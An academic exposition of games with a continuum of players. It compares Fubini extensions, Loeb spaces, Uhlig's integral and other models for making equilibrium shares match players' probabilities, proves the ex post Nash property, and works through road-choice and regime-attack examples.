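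In Schmeidler's theorems, the shares in a randomised profile are by definition averages of the players' probabilities. Hammond describes a similar step in a 1986 model of Truman Bewley's, which takes the population's total consumption to be the average of what its members expect to consume. With shares defined this way, the proof for identical players is complete, but it does not yet cover drivers who actually draw lots each morning.

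Mário Páscoa argued in articles of 1993 and 1998 that this gap matters. The later article, *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers*, defines a mixed equilibrium as a probability measure on the set of all pure profiles, the product of the players' individual lotteries. Each player evaluates an action by its expected payoff over the profiles that might result, whereas in Schmeidler's definition the player evaluates it once, against the randomised profile itself. Because the law of large numbers can fail, the two definitions may have different equilibria. Páscoa studies when equilibria of the first kind exist and how closely pure profiles can approximate them, and shows that the two definitions agree under an assumption about the continuity of payoffs. A condition on payoffs makes sense because Kolmogorov's probabilities alone don't determine the expected value of a payoff that depends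 on the share of heads.

### Measurable profiles and independent choice

The coin flips also strengthen Shapley's objection that payoffs are undefined if the players who take some action form a non-measurable set. In the pure reading, this can happen only out of equilibrium, but in the mixed reading it can happen in equilibrium. Even if every driver uses the prescribed probabilities, the set of drivers on road A might have no size, and then road A has no defined travel time. Mas-Colell's approach through distributions does not remove the difficulty, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think Shapley's objection applies to it too.

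The related objection, that measurability makes players with nearby indices act alike, comes from work on trade. *Noncooperative Exchange With a Continuum of Traders* (Dubey and Shapley, 1977) models a large economy as a game in two versions, one with paper money, borrowing and bankruptcy, and the other with a valuable good as money and no borrowing. In both, the traders choose their strategies separately, and Dubey and Shapley treat the measurability of the combined choices as a basic problem. They returned to it in the last section of *Noncooperative general exchange with a continuum of traders* (1994).

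We can illustrate the objection in the road game by comparing each driver with the one whose index is 0.001 higher. If the drivers in [0, 0.6] take A and the others take B, the two choose differently only when 0.6 lies between them, which is true for 0.1 per cent of drivers. If each driver independently takes A with probability 0.6, the two differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Other pure profiles can switch between the roads more often, but for any measurable profile, the share of drivers who differ from a neighbour at distance h tends to zero as h does, whereas with independent choices the probability of a difference is 0.48 however small h is.

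Doob's article contains a general version of this contrast. As Getoor reports, a random process has a jointly measurable version if, for almost every t, X(t + h) converges in probability to X(t) as h tends to zero. For coin flips, this would mean that coins with nearby indices give the same result with probability close to one. Independent coins violate the condition at every t. Doob later concluded that processes with mutually independent values are useful only when the index is discrete.

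One might reply to Dubey and Shapley that the indices are just names, which is a fair defence of the pure reading but doesn't help the mixed one. If 60 per cent of identical drivers always take A, we can number the drivers after the fact so that those on A come first, and the profile is then measurable although nobody has copied a neighbour. In the mixed reading, the drivers need their numbers before they flip their coins, and a numbering that makes one morning's results measurable will usually not work for the next morning's.

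## Player spaces on which the law of large numbers is exact

Every method of making shares equal to probabilities for a continuum of independent players gives something up. The most common method, from Sun's 2006 article, keeps the independent draws and the rule that we can average over players and over records in either order, but it gives up ordinary length as the measure of a group of players.

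### The Fubini extension

The usual product of a player space and a sample space measures only those sets of pairs (player, record) that we can build from rectangles. A Fubini extension measures more sets. It agrees with the usual product on the old ones, and every set D that it measures meets three conditions:

- for almost every player, the records that form a pair in D with that player are an event;
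- for almost every record, the players who form a pair in D with that record are a measurable group;
- the average probability of these events over players and the average size of these groups over records both equal the size of D.

In the road game, let D be the set of pairs (driver, morning) in which the driver takes road A. The conditions then mean that each driver's probability of taking A is defined, and that the share of drivers on A is defined on almost every morning. They also mean that if every driver's probability is 0.6, this share averages 0.6 over all mornings.

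The usual product meets these conditions, but independent coin flips for the players are not measurable in it. An extension is rich if some function gives every pair (player, record) a number between 0 and 1, is measurable in the extension, and makes the numbers of almost every two players independent and uniformly distributed. One such function is enough for every lottery. For example, a driver can take A with probability 0.6 by choosing it whenever the number is below 0.6. Khan and colleagues state more generally that independent draws on a rich extension can produce any measurable assignment of lotteries to players.

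Independence here means that almost every player's draw is independent of almost every other player's. A player's draw can therefore still be correlated with the draws of a group of measure zero, such as the other people in the same household, as Sun and Zhang (2008) point out in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*.

### The exact law and its converse

By the exact law of large numbers, if players' draws are measurable in a Fubini extension and independent in this sense, then with probability one the realised distribution of actions equals the average of the players' distributions. The same holds within any group of positive size.

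We can prove this for fair coins with the method that led to the impossibility result for the usual product. As before, X(t) is 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and Y is the integral of X(t) over a group S. The earlier proof treated pairs of players in a single step, but a Fubini extension covers pairs of one player and one record, so we now need two steps. First we fix a player s and obtain

E[X(s) Y] = ∫_S E[X(s) X(t)] dt = 0,

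because almost every t is independent of s. This is true for almost every s. Then we integrate over s:

E[Y²] = ∫_S E[X(s) Y] ds = 0.

So Y is zero with probability one, and exactly half of the group gets heads.

In the usual product, this led to a contradiction because we could build the set of pairs with heads from rectangles. In a rich extension, that set is one of the added sets, so its measure need not be zero.

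The converse is also true. Suppose that exactly half of each group gets heads with probability one, and let E be any event. Changing the order of averaging shows that the average of P(t gets heads and E) over the players t in a group S is P(E) times the average share of S with heads over the records in E, which is ½P(E). Since this holds for every group S, P(t gets heads and E) = ½P(E) for almost every player t, so almost every player's coin is independent of E. If E is the event that player s gets heads, then the coins of s and almost every t are independent.

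Sun (2019), in *Modeling Large Societies with Uncertainty*, combines the two directions by showing that any two of three properties imply the third. The properties are that the draws are measurable in some Fubini extension, that they are independent, and that the shares in every group are certain. Sun concludes that the Fubini extension is the only right framework for individual shocks. The theorem supports this for a modeller who wants the shares to be certain in every group, but a modeller who needs certainty only for the whole population has other options.

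The law also applies to repeated draws. If drivers draw afresh on two mornings, then with probability one 36 per cent of them take A both times, 16 per cent take B both times and 48 per cent change roads. An observer who can follow individual drivers could therefore distinguish this population from one in which everybody has a fixed route, even though road A carries 60 per cent of the traffic in both.

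### Which player spaces qualify

A rich Fubini extension exists only if the player space is saturated. If the space is not saturated, countably many groups generate all the measurable groups in some part S of positive size. With a rich Fubini extension, the exact law would then give records in which the players with heads make up half of each of these groups, and therefore half of every measurable group in S. This is impossible, because the players in S with heads are themselves a measurable group of positive size, and they make up all of it.

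Podczeck (2008), in *On existence of rich Fubini extensions*, proved that saturation is also sufficient, since every saturated player space forms a rich extension with some sample space, which must itself be saturated. Under the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, any two given saturated spaces have a rich extension. Without this hypothesis, the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle whether some pairs have one. This matters little in game theory, where the modeller can choose the sample space to suit the players.

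The players can still be the points of [0,1] if we also assign sizes to some sets that have no length. Sun and Zhang construct such a player space by splitting [0,1] into a continuum of disjoint pieces, each of which meets every set of positive length but contains no such set. The piece a player belongs to acts as a second coordinate, like the one that turned the interval into a square in the game with t and −t. Here, though, the second coordinates come from a saturated space. All the players in a piece share one draw, which is harmless because every piece has size zero in the extended measure. Podczeck shows that any saturated extension of ordinary length works.

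The drawback is that almost every realised profile is non-measurable in the ordinary sense. On almost every morning, the drivers on A make up 60 per cent of every interval, which is impossible for a set that has a length. It is therefore true only in the extended measure that 60 per cent of the drivers are on A. On the other hand, Dubey and Shapley's complaint that measurable profiles make neighbours act alike no longer applies, because neighbours now differ as often as any two independent drivers. Shapley's own objection survives in part, because some groups still have no size. Players who chose freely could form such a group, but players who draw independently do so with probability zero.

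### Hyperfinite populations

Sun's first examples of rich extensions came from Peter Loeb's 1975 construction. It uses nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large whole numbers and infinitely small positive numbers to the ordinary ones while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. Let N be an infinitely large whole number, and suppose there are N players, each with weight 1/N. This population is hyperfinite, which means we can calculate with it as if it were finite. For example, we can find the share of players on a road by counting them and dividing by N, and we can handle N independent draws without any special theory.

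Loeb's construction then rounds every size to the nearest real number. The weight 1/N rounds to 0, so each player is negligible, but a group of N/2 players still has size ½. Loeb proved that the rounded sizes extend to a countably additive measure.

The law of large numbers on this space follows from the calculation for finite populations. If N drivers independently take A with probability 0.6, the share on A has variance 0.24/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the share differs from 0.6 by more than 0.01 is at most 2400/N, which is 0.0024 for a million drivers. For an infinitely large N, this probability is infinitely small and rounds to zero. The same holds for every other margin, so after rounding, the share on A is 0.6 with probability one.

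The hyperfinite population can be thought of as representing a whole sequence of ever larger finite populations, so an exact result about it usually translates into an approximate result about large finite games. Sun's 1996 article on Loeb spaces makes such a translation, showing that suitable versions of the law of large numbers hold for long lists of random variables if and only if almost all pairs are nearly independent.

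Loeb spaces are saturated and also homogeneous, which means that if two assignments of payoff functions to the players have the same distribution, some renumbering of the players turns one into the other, except on a set of measure zero. This fails on [0,1] for the game with t and −t, which has a pure equilibrium under one numbering and none under another.

The drawback is that the players no longer resemble points on a line. Whenever we assign real numbers to the players of a Loeb space in a measurable way, almost every number that occurs is assigned to at least as many players as there are points in [0,1]. Podczeck infers that even if we use the numbers from 0 to 1 as names for these players, the resulting measure cannot extend ordinary length. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find the approach mathematically very elegant but look for a conceptually simpler one.

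### Uhlig's integral

Uhlig keeps the ordinary interval and Kolmogorov's coins but redefines the population average. If we divide [0,1] into n equal intervals and pick one driver from each, the share of these drivers who take A has mean 0.6 and variance 0.24/n, whichever drivers we pick. As n grows, this share converges in mean square to 0.6, and Uhlig defines the population share as this limit.

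The definition correctly describes what an opinion poll would find. Hammond and Sun prove in *Characterization of Risk* that the law of large numbers holds for a large random sample of players if and only if the draws have an integral of this kind (a Pettis integral) and satisfy a bound on their size.

But the integral depends only on the players' probabilities and the correlations between them, not on who takes which road on a given morning. In the extension of Kolmogorov's model where only 30 per cent of the drivers take A, Uhlig's integral is still 0.6, which gives a travel time of 22 minutes on road A when the actual time is 16. Podczeck notes that Sun sees difficulties in interpreting this approach, and this example shows that they can be serious.

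Hammond and Sun's extension of the product space, from their work on joint measurability, has a similar limitation. It makes independent draws measurable but allows integration only over records first and then over players. It therefore also gives 0.6 but does not determine the share on any particular morning.

### Countable populations and finitely additive sizes

Another option is to number the players 1, 2, 3, … and define the size of a group as its long-run frequency. If every driver independently takes A with probability 0.6, the frequency of drivers on A is 0.6 with probability one by the ordinary law of large numbers, and the sample space needs no extension. However, long-run frequency is not countably additive.

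Al-Najjar's large discrete populations belong to this family. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the players as a countable grid that is dense in [0,1], such as the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. Al-Najjar shows that, under suitable conditions, this model and the continuum are equivalent, and that the equilibria of the discrete games he considers have pure counterparts.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give every set of players a size. They assume only that sizes add up across finitely many disjoint groups, and that for any ε > 0 we can divide the population into finitely many groups, each smaller than ε. Every group then has subgroups of every smaller size, so we can still divide a type among its best replies in any proportions. Every profile is measurable, which answers Shapley's objection completely. Players take pure actions, and the model has no random draws.

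As we saw, the short-cut game, in which player n gains 1/n − s from a road used by a share s of the population, has no equilibrium when the players are numbered in this way. The reason is that the sizes of groups are not countably additive. In a form of the definition used in Stinchcombe's *Mislaid Pieces in Finitely Additive Population Games*, sizes are countably additive if, whenever a sequence of shrinking groups has no member in common, their sizes tend to zero. The groups {n, n+1, n+2, …} have no common member, yet each has size 1. So for any positive number, almost all players have an advantage 1/n below it, although nobody's advantage is zero. If a group of size 1 had an advantage of exactly zero, its members would be indifferent at s = 0, and all of them staying on the main road would be an equilibrium.

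Approximate equilibria still exist because we can round the payoffs. If payoffs are bounded and equicontinuous (a small change in the shares has a small effect on every player's payoff, with the same bound for all players), then finitely many payoff functions approximate all of them to within ε. Rounding each player's payoff function to one of these gives a game with finitely many types, which has an exact equilibrium. In the original game, no player can gain more than a small multiple of ε by deviating from this equilibrium.

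Without such a condition, even approximate equilibria can fail to exist. Suppose that player n gains 1 − ns from the short cut, or −1 if that is larger. If s is positive, all but finitely many players lose 1 by using the short cut, including almost all of those who are on it. If s is zero, everybody would gain 1 by using it. So in any profile, there is a group of positive size whose members could each gain 1 by switching. Each player's payoff is continuous in s, but it changes more sharply with s for players with higher numbers. Khan, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling large societies*, show in general that approximate equilibria on finitely additive player spaces need additional assumptions. They also argue that a good model of a large society should reflect the limits of equilibria in large finite ones, and that this requires countable additivity.

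How much is lost depends on what the equilibrium is used for. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider players such as commuters, who may always be slightly wrong about the traffic. Their players choose best replies to beliefs that are within ε of what they can observe, so approximation is part of the situation being modelled. Al-Najjar's more demanding equilibrium is a single profile in which, for every ε > 0, more than a share 1 − ε of the players are within ε of their best payoff. The short-cut game has such an equilibrium, with everybody on the main road, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give another game that has ordinary approximate equilibria and none of Al-Najjar's kind.

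In their work on the ex post Nash property, Khan and colleagues argue that a countable population does not support a meaningful theory of mixed equilibria, even though the ordinary law of large numbers seems to give the right shares. They cite a proposition of Sun's as the reason.

### Exchangeable players

Hellwig (2022), in *Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity*, assumes that players' types, or private characteristics, are exchangeable instead of independent. Types are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when players trade places. Hellwig shows that uncertainty then splits into a macro part common to all players and a micro part specific to each player, and that a law of large numbers holds for the micro part.

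For example, suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that drivers' preferences are independent given the weather. Each driver prefers A with probability 0.7 when it rains and 0.5 when it is dry. A driver prefers A with probability 0.6 overall, but two drivers both prefer it with probability (0.49 + 0.25)/2 = 0.37, while independence would imply 0.36. The share of drivers who prefer A equals the probability given the weather, so it is 0.7 or 0.5 and never 0.6. The variance of this share is 0.01, which equals the difference between 0.37 and 0.36.

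Exchangeability is often easier to defend than independence, because it requires only that nothing distinguishes one player from another in advance. In Hellwig's model, exchangeability holds for the prior beliefs if and only if it holds for the beliefs players form after learning their own types. But exchangeability alone doesn't make the share constant. The macro part must also be constant, as it is when identical players know the game and randomise without any common signal.

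### Assuming the law

Many economists assume the law of large numbers in their models, calling it "no aggregate uncertainty". *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics* distinguishes a weak version, which concerns the whole population, from a strong version, which applies to every group. On [0,1], Judd's extension makes the weak version consistent with independent draws, but Feldman and Gilles's argument rules out the strong version.

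The weak version can hold even when players' results don't vary as independent draws should. Sun's 2019 slides recall a theorem of Doob's that lets us choose any fixed assignment of results to players and declare that, with probability one, the realised results agree with it for all but countably many players. For example, although each driver independently takes A with probability 0.6, we could have the drivers in [0, 0.6] take A every morning and the others take B, with countably many exceptions. The share on A is then correct, but almost every driver takes the same route from one day to the next.

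Recent work on games with a continuum of players more often gets the exact law of large numbers from a rich Fubini extension. *Brownian motion on the Fubini extension space and applications* (2025) uses one to give every member of a continuum an independent Brownian motion, a continuous random path. *General Leader-Follower Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Graphon Games with Indefinite Control Weights* (2026) studies players whose influence on one another varies from pair to pair. It uses both the exact law and a conditional version for draws that are independent only given some common information, like the weather in the example.

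### Comparing the models

The table compares the approaches by whether draws are independent, whether shares are defined, and whether equilibria exist when players may differ.

| | Independent draws | Shares | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Fubini extension, including Loeb spaces | Yes, for almost every pair | Defined and certain in every group | Exact, with continuous payoffs and compact action sets |
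| Law assumed on [0,1] | Yes | Certain by assumption, in finitely many groups | Pure ones can fail if there are uncountably many actions |
| Uhlig's integral on [0,1] | Yes | Defined as averages, not as realised shares | Exact in randomised profiles |
| Countable population with long-run frequencies | Yes | Certain in any group that has a frequency | Approximate, under extra conditions |
| Sizes for all sets of players | Not modelled | Always defined | Approximate, under extra conditions |
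| Exchangeable players | Only given the macro part | Certain given the macro part | Not settled by exchangeability |

With identical players, finitely many actions and continuous payoffs, every player space in the table has a pure equilibrium, so the last column matters much less. The models differ mainly in how they treat the draws.

Equilibrium often requires players with the same characteristics to make different choices, so a model of a large population must represent such players as distinct. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) captures this with nowhere equivalence, which requires more subgroups of players than the characteristics alone can pick out. The paper shows that several successful models fit this scheme, namely Mas-Colell's distributions, Loeb spaces, saturated spaces and models that attach an interval of players to every characteristic. It also proves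 that the condition is necessary for equilibrium outcomes to depend only on the distribution of characteristics.

Nowhere equivalence concerns pure choices, and independent draws require more. The unit square satisfies nowhere equivalence when payoffs depend on only one coordinate, but it isn't saturated, so it has no rich Fubini extension. In the extreme case of identical players, the pure reading needs only [0,1] with ordinary length. The mixed reading still needs a saturated player space if the share of players choosing each action is to be certain in every group.

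## Randomised equilibria that become pure once the draws are made

On a saturated player space, we can define a mixed profile, in which the players actually draw their actions, and compare it with a randomised profile, which records only their probabilities. In their work on the ex post Nash property, Khan and colleagues proved that the equilibria of one kind correspond to the equilibria of the other (Theorem 1). They also proved that a mixed profile is an equilibrium exactly when almost no player wants to change action after seeing everyone's draws (Theorem 2).

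The problem behind Theorem 2 goes back to Aumann, who in 1974 wanted to justify viewing an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement. He suggested that one way to do this was to find assumptions under which the probability that some player wants to renege is zero. In the 1980s, auction theorists took up a similar idea and looked for auctions in which no bidder would revise a bid after seeing the other bids.

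### Two definitions of equilibrium

Players may have different continuous payoff functions u_i(a, τ), and the action set is a compact metric space. The formulas below are for finitely many actions; with infinitely many, integrals replace the sums.

Let h be a randomised profile that gives player i the probabilities h_i, and let ξ be the average of the h_i over all players. Then h is an equilibrium if, for almost every player i,

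Σ h_i(a) u_i(a, ξ) ≥ Σ q(a) u_i(a, ξ) for every list of probabilities q.

This is Schmeidler's definition for anonymous games. The only randomness in it is the player's own lottery, because ξ is a fixed list of numbers.

A mixed profile g gives player i the action g_i(ω) in record ω. It has to be measurable in a rich Fubini extension, and the actions of almost every two players have to be independent. Each record ω yields a pure profile with its own action distribution τ_ω, which could in principle differ from one record to the next. The profile g is an equilibrium if, for almost every player i,

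E[u_i(g_i, τ_ω)] ≥ E[u_i(η, τ_ω)] for every random action η.

The random action η can be any function of the record, so the definition even allows a deviator to see all the other players' draws before choosing. This would be a big advantage in a two-player game, but the proof of Theorem 1 shows that it doesn't help in a large anonymous game, because the draws always add up to the same shares.

### Theorem 1: the two definitions agree

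A mixed profile induces a randomised one when we keep only the probabilities with which each player takes each action. We lift a randomised profile to a mixed one by finding independent draws with the given probabilities. Theorem 1 states that every mixed equilibrium induces a randomised equilibrium, and that every randomised equilibrium lifts to a mixed one.

Any randomised profile can be lifted, whether or not it is an equilibrium, because independent draws on a rich extension can produce any measurable assignment of lotteries to players.

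For the first half of the theorem, let g be a mixed equilibrium, let h_i be the distribution of g_i, and let ξ be the average of the h_i. By the exact law of large numbers, τ_ω = ξ with probability one. Player i's expected payoff is therefore

E[u_i(g_i, τ_ω)] = E[u_i(g_i, ξ)] = Σ h_i(a) u_i(a, ξ).

The first step uses the exact law. The second holds because ξ is constant, so only the probabilities of i's own actions matter, not how i's draw relates to anyone else's. The same calculation applies to a deviation η. Every list of probabilities q is the distribution of some random action η, because a uniformly distributed random number is defined on the sample space. The two equilibrium conditions are therefore the same inequality, and h is an equilibrium.

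For the second half, we lift the randomised equilibrium h to a mixed profile g. The exact law again gives τ_ω = ξ with probability one, and we then apply the earlier calculation in reverse.

Without the exact law, the theorem can fail. In the extension of Kolmogorov's model where only 30 per cent of the drivers take road A, the randomised profile with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium, but the draws do not form one. Páscoa's *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* addresses this problem with a condition on payoffs, whereas Theorem 1 places the condition on the player space.

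### Theorem 2: no regrets after the draws

A mixed profile has the ex post Nash property if, with probability one, the realised profile is a pure equilibrium, meaning that almost every player's action is a best reply to the realised shares τ_ω. Theorem 2 shows that a mixed profile is an equilibrium if and only if it has this property.

Suppose first that g is a mixed equilibrium. The proof has four steps.

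1. By the exact law, the realised shares τ_ω equal ξ with probability one. We can therefore replace τ_ω with ξ in the equilibrium condition.
2. Take a player i for whom the condition holds, and let a* be a best reply of i's to ξ. By the condition, E[u_i(g_i, ξ)] is at least u_i(a*, ξ). But no action earns more than a* against ξ, and an average can only equal the maximum if the player gets the maximum with probability one. So for almost every player, the drawn action is a best reply to ξ with probability one.
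3. We now swap the order and conclude that, with probability one, almost every player's drawn action is a best reply to ξ. Let D be the set of pairs (player, record) in which the player has drawn an inferior action. For almost every player, the records in D have probability zero, so D has size zero. In a Fubini extension it follows that, for almost every record, the players in D form a set of size zero.
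4. By the exact law again, ξ equals the realised shares, so almost every player's action is a best reply to what the others actually did.

Conversely, suppose that g has the ex post Nash property. Then, with probability one, almost every player has drawn a best reply to the realised shares, which equal ξ by the exact law. Swapping the order back, we find that almost every player draws a best reply to ξ with probability one. For such a player, any random action η earns no more than g_i in almost every record, and so no more on average. Hence g is an equilibrium.

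Step 2 also implies that, in equilibrium, almost every player receives the highest possible payoff against ξ with probability one, even though the player's action varies from record to record.

### Why the swap needs a Fubini extension

The change of word order in step 3 changes the meaning. Suppose that A gives a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0, whatever the others do, and that every player on [0,1] takes A with probability one. Each player then takes the best reply with probability one. But by the theorem of Doob's that Sun recalls, we can extend Kolmogorov's model, without changing any single player's probabilities, so that with probability one all but countably many players take B.

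The two statements are not equivalent because each player may have a different exceptional set of records. Each set has probability zero, but there is a continuum of them, and together they can cover almost every record. Requiring optimality for every player instead of almost every player would not make the statements equivalent, since optimality already holds for every player in the example.

A Fubini extension rules this out, because it requires the average over players of the probability of taking B to equal the average over records of the share on B. In the example, the first average is 0 and the second is 1. Hammond and Sun's smaller extension of the product space is not enough, since it allows integration only over records first. They call the reverse order meaningless in their setting, because the realised profile is in general not measurable. With their extension, steps 1 and 2 would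 still give a statement about each player separately, but not about the population in a given record.

### An attack on a regime

Khan and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a game in which people decide whether to attack a regime. They adapted it from *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), where the attack may be a run on a bank, speculation against a currency or a revolution. Let τ be the share of the population that attacks, θ the strength of the regime, and c a number between 0 and 1 that measures the cost of attacking. Everybody knows θ. The payoff is (1 − c)(τ − θ) from attacking and 0 from refraining.

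Let θ = 0.3 and c = 0.5.

| Share attacking | Payoff from attacking | Best reply | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | Refrain | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | Either | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Attack | No |
| 1 | 0.35 | Attack | Yes |

The game has three equilibrium shares. In one equilibrium nobody attacks, because a lone attacker would lose, and in another everybody attacks, because a player who refrained would give up 0.35. The symmetric mixed profile is the same as the pure one in these two equilibria, since everyone plays a single action with probability one.

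When a share of 0.3 attacks, every player is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Suppose that each player attacks with probability 0.3. This is a randomised equilibrium, and by Theorem 1 it lifts to a mixed equilibrium, in which the players actually draw their actions. With probability one, exactly 30 per cent then attack. Attackers and non-attackers both earn 0, so no player who learns the result would gain by switching. The realised profile is therefore a pure equilibrium, as Theorem 2 requires. If the players drew again, a different 30 per cent would attack, and that profile would also be a pure equilibrium.

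If everyone attacks with probability 0.5, half of the population attacks, attacking yields a payoff of 0.1, and the half who refrained regret it. By Theorem 2, this profile cannot be an equilibrium.

The ex post Nash property does not make an equilibrium stable in every sense. If 31 per cent attacked for some reason outside the model, the payoff from attacking would be 0.005 and everybody would want to join. If 29 per cent did, all the attackers would want to stop. Independent draws by a continuum of players never produce such deviations, so the theorem does not cover them.

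In the original game of Angeletos and colleagues, the only equilibria are the two in which everybody acts alike. An attack pays 1 − c if the share attacking is at least θ, so that the regime falls, and −c otherwise. A player is then indifferent only if the regime falls with probability c. But when a continuum of players draw independently, the share attacking is certain, so the regime either falls for sure or survives for sure. The two theorems do not cover this game because its payoffs jump at τ = θ.

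### Purification by construction and by drawing

In Theorem 2, the players draw their actions as the mixed equilibrium prescribes, and almost every possible outcome is a pure equilibrium. Schmeidler's theorem also leads from a randomised equilibrium to a pure one, but someone has to construct the pure equilibrium by dividing the players among their best replies. Kalai (2006), in *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, calls the property in Theorem 2 self-purification and considers it the stronger result; his own version is approximate and concerns large finite games.

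On a continuum, each route covers cases that the other does not. If there are finitely many actions, the construction works on [0,1] with ordinary length, where the exact law fails for some groups. Theorem 2 needs a saturated player space but allows any compact set of actions.

The game with t and −t has no pure equilibrium on [0,1] if each player has a different payoff function, but it has one on a saturated extension of [0,1]. If each player t there tosses a coin to choose between t and −t, then with probability one play is exactly uniform and everybody is indifferent between the two, so the realised choices form a pure equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the non-existence result, because the realised profile is not measurable in the ordinary sense.

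The same reasoning gives another proof that games on saturated spaces have pure equilibria. Mas-Colell's theorem provides an equilibrium distribution, which gives a randomised equilibrium where players with the same payoff function use the same lottery. We lift this to a mixed equilibrium and let each player draw an action. The drawn actions form a pure equilibrium with probability one, so at least one pure equilibrium exists.

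Schmeidler's game, in which each player tries to offset the balance of the players below, is not anonymous, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it directly. But the exact law of large numbers holds within every group of players. If everyone on a saturated extension of [0,1] chooses 1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, then with probability one the balance is zero at every rational point and, by continuity, at every other point. Almost every realised profile is therefore a pure equilibrium, although the game has no pure equilibrium on [0,1] with Lebesgue measure.

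### Why matching pennies is different

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability ½. Whatever the draws, the loser would have won with the other choice, so the result is never a pure equilibrium.

In this two-player game, the proof fails at the exact law of large numbers. Step 2 still holds, since each player's drawn action is a best reply to the opponent's probabilities. The swap in step 3 is trivial because there are only two players and four outcomes. But player 2 chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and the single choice that results can't match that even split. Player 1's action was a good reply to player 2's probabilities, but it may be a bad reply to the action player 2 actually draws.

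Kalai turns matching pennies into a population game with k men and k women. A man's payoff is the proportion of women whose choice he matches, and a woman's is the proportion of men whose choice she doesn't match. With k = 1 this is the original game. If we replace each group with a continuum in which everybody tosses a fair coin, then with probability one exactly half of each group chooses heads. Either choice then earns ½, so nobody would gain by switching after the coins are tossed.

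In this version, each person's payoff comes from the whole of the other group. If instead each man met one woman drawn at random, the proportions would be the same, and each man would still be indifferent after learning them. But a man who lost to his partner would wish he had chosen differently. The theorem rules out regret about how the population's draws came out, but not about a particular meeting.

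### Random payoffs

In a 2002 survey, Khan and Sun considered games in which the players' payoff functions are also random, and independent of one another. Such a game has an equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, the action distribution is constant, and with probability one the realised actions are an equilibrium of the game with the realised payoffs.

In the road game, suppose that each morning every driver independently has, with probability ½, a delivery that adds 3 minutes to the trip by road B. On almost every morning exactly half of the drivers have a delivery, and the equilibrium shares are the same as when a fixed half of the drivers have one. A driver who learned everybody's delivery plans and routes would still make the same choice.

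Sun extends the result to games in which players have private information about their own characteristics, or types, which may be correlated. If such a game has a mixed equilibrium that satisfies a measurability condition, then with probability one the realised strategies form a pure equilibrium of the same game, where a pure strategy specifies an action for each type. The uncertainty about types remains. If the types are also independent, no player regrets their action after learning everybody's types and actions. Regret is possible when types are correlated. For example, if rain makes deliveries more common, the share of drivers on each road depends on the weather, and a driver who chose without knowing the weather may regret the choice.

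### Identical players

With identical players, the theorems extend the equivalence of shares and probabilities to the case in which players actually draw their actions. With finitely many actions, the mixed reading, the pure reading and the best-reply condition for a list of shares τ* therefore remain equivalent in this case. They are also equivalent to a fourth statement, that if all players draw independently with probabilities τ*, the realised profile is a pure equilibrium with probability one.

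By the exact law, the realised profile has shares τ* with probability one, so if every pure profile with these shares is an equilibrium, the realised one is too. Conversely, a single pure equilibrium with shares τ* establishes the best-reply condition.

This proof does not need the swap, because with identical players any assignment of actions with the right shares is an equilibrium. Step 3 ensures that almost nobody has drawn the wrong action, which matters only when players differ. The argument here requires only that the shares in the whole population be certain, and Judd's extension on [0,1] provides that. A saturated space is therefore convenient but not necessary for identical players with finitely many actions.

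In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) give an example from the pandemic in which staying at home has payoff h and going out has payoff 1 − p, where p is the proportion of the other players who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player goes out with probability 1 − h. Gradwohl and Kalai ask whether players would stick to their choices after learning from the news how many people were out.

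Let h = 0.4, so that each player goes out with probability 0.6. With only two players, both go out with probability 0.36, and each then gets 0 and would rather have stayed at home. Both stay at home with probability 0.16, and each then gets 0.4 but could have had 1 by going out. So with probability 0.52, both want to change their choice once they learn the outcome. With a continuum of players, exactly 60 per cent go out, so going out and staying at home both give 0.4, and the players learn nothing new from the outcome.

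## Games with many but finitely many players

Real populations are finite, so a result about a continuum is useful only if it holds approximately for a large number of players. The two-road game allows an exact comparison. Let n identical drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 + 20x minutes when a share x of them use it, and road B, which takes 18 + 10(1 − x) minutes. With a continuum of drivers, the equilibrium share on A is 0.6 and both roads take 22 minutes. With n drivers, a driver who switches roads changes x by 1/n.

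### The road game with n drivers

With ten drivers, every pure equilibrium has six drivers on A and four on B, and everybody travels for 22 minutes. A driver who moved from A to B would need 23 minutes, and one who moved from B to A would need 24. All ten therefore strictly prefer their own road, whereas drivers in the continuum are indifferent between the roads. There are 210 such equilibria, one for each choice of the six drivers on A.

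Suppose k of the n drivers take A. The drivers on A do not want to move if k is at most 0.6n + ⅓, and the drivers on B do not want to move if k is at least 0.6n − ⅔. Exactly one whole number lies in this range, so the game has pure equilibria for every n, and the share of drivers on A in these equilibria is within 2/(3n) of 0.6. Identical drivers may then have different travel times. With seven drivers, the four on A need 21.4 minutes and the three on B need 22.3, but no driver on B gains by switching because a fifth car on A would raise the time there to 24.3.

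In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability p. A driver who takes A expects (n − 1)p others to be there, and a driver who takes B expects (n − 1)(1 − p) others. The expected travel times are equal when

10 + 20 × [1 + (n − 1)p]/n = 18 + 10 × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)]/n,

which gives

p = (18n − 20)/(30(n − 1)) = 0.6 − 1/(15(n − 1)).

For ten drivers, p is 16/27, or about 0.593, and the expected journey takes 22.67 minutes. With n drivers, it takes 22 + 20/(3n) minutes. The value of p is slightly below 0.6 because each driver adds 20/n minutes to road A by taking it, but only 10/n to road B. This makes A slightly less attractive, so the others must use it slightly less to keep the roads equally good.

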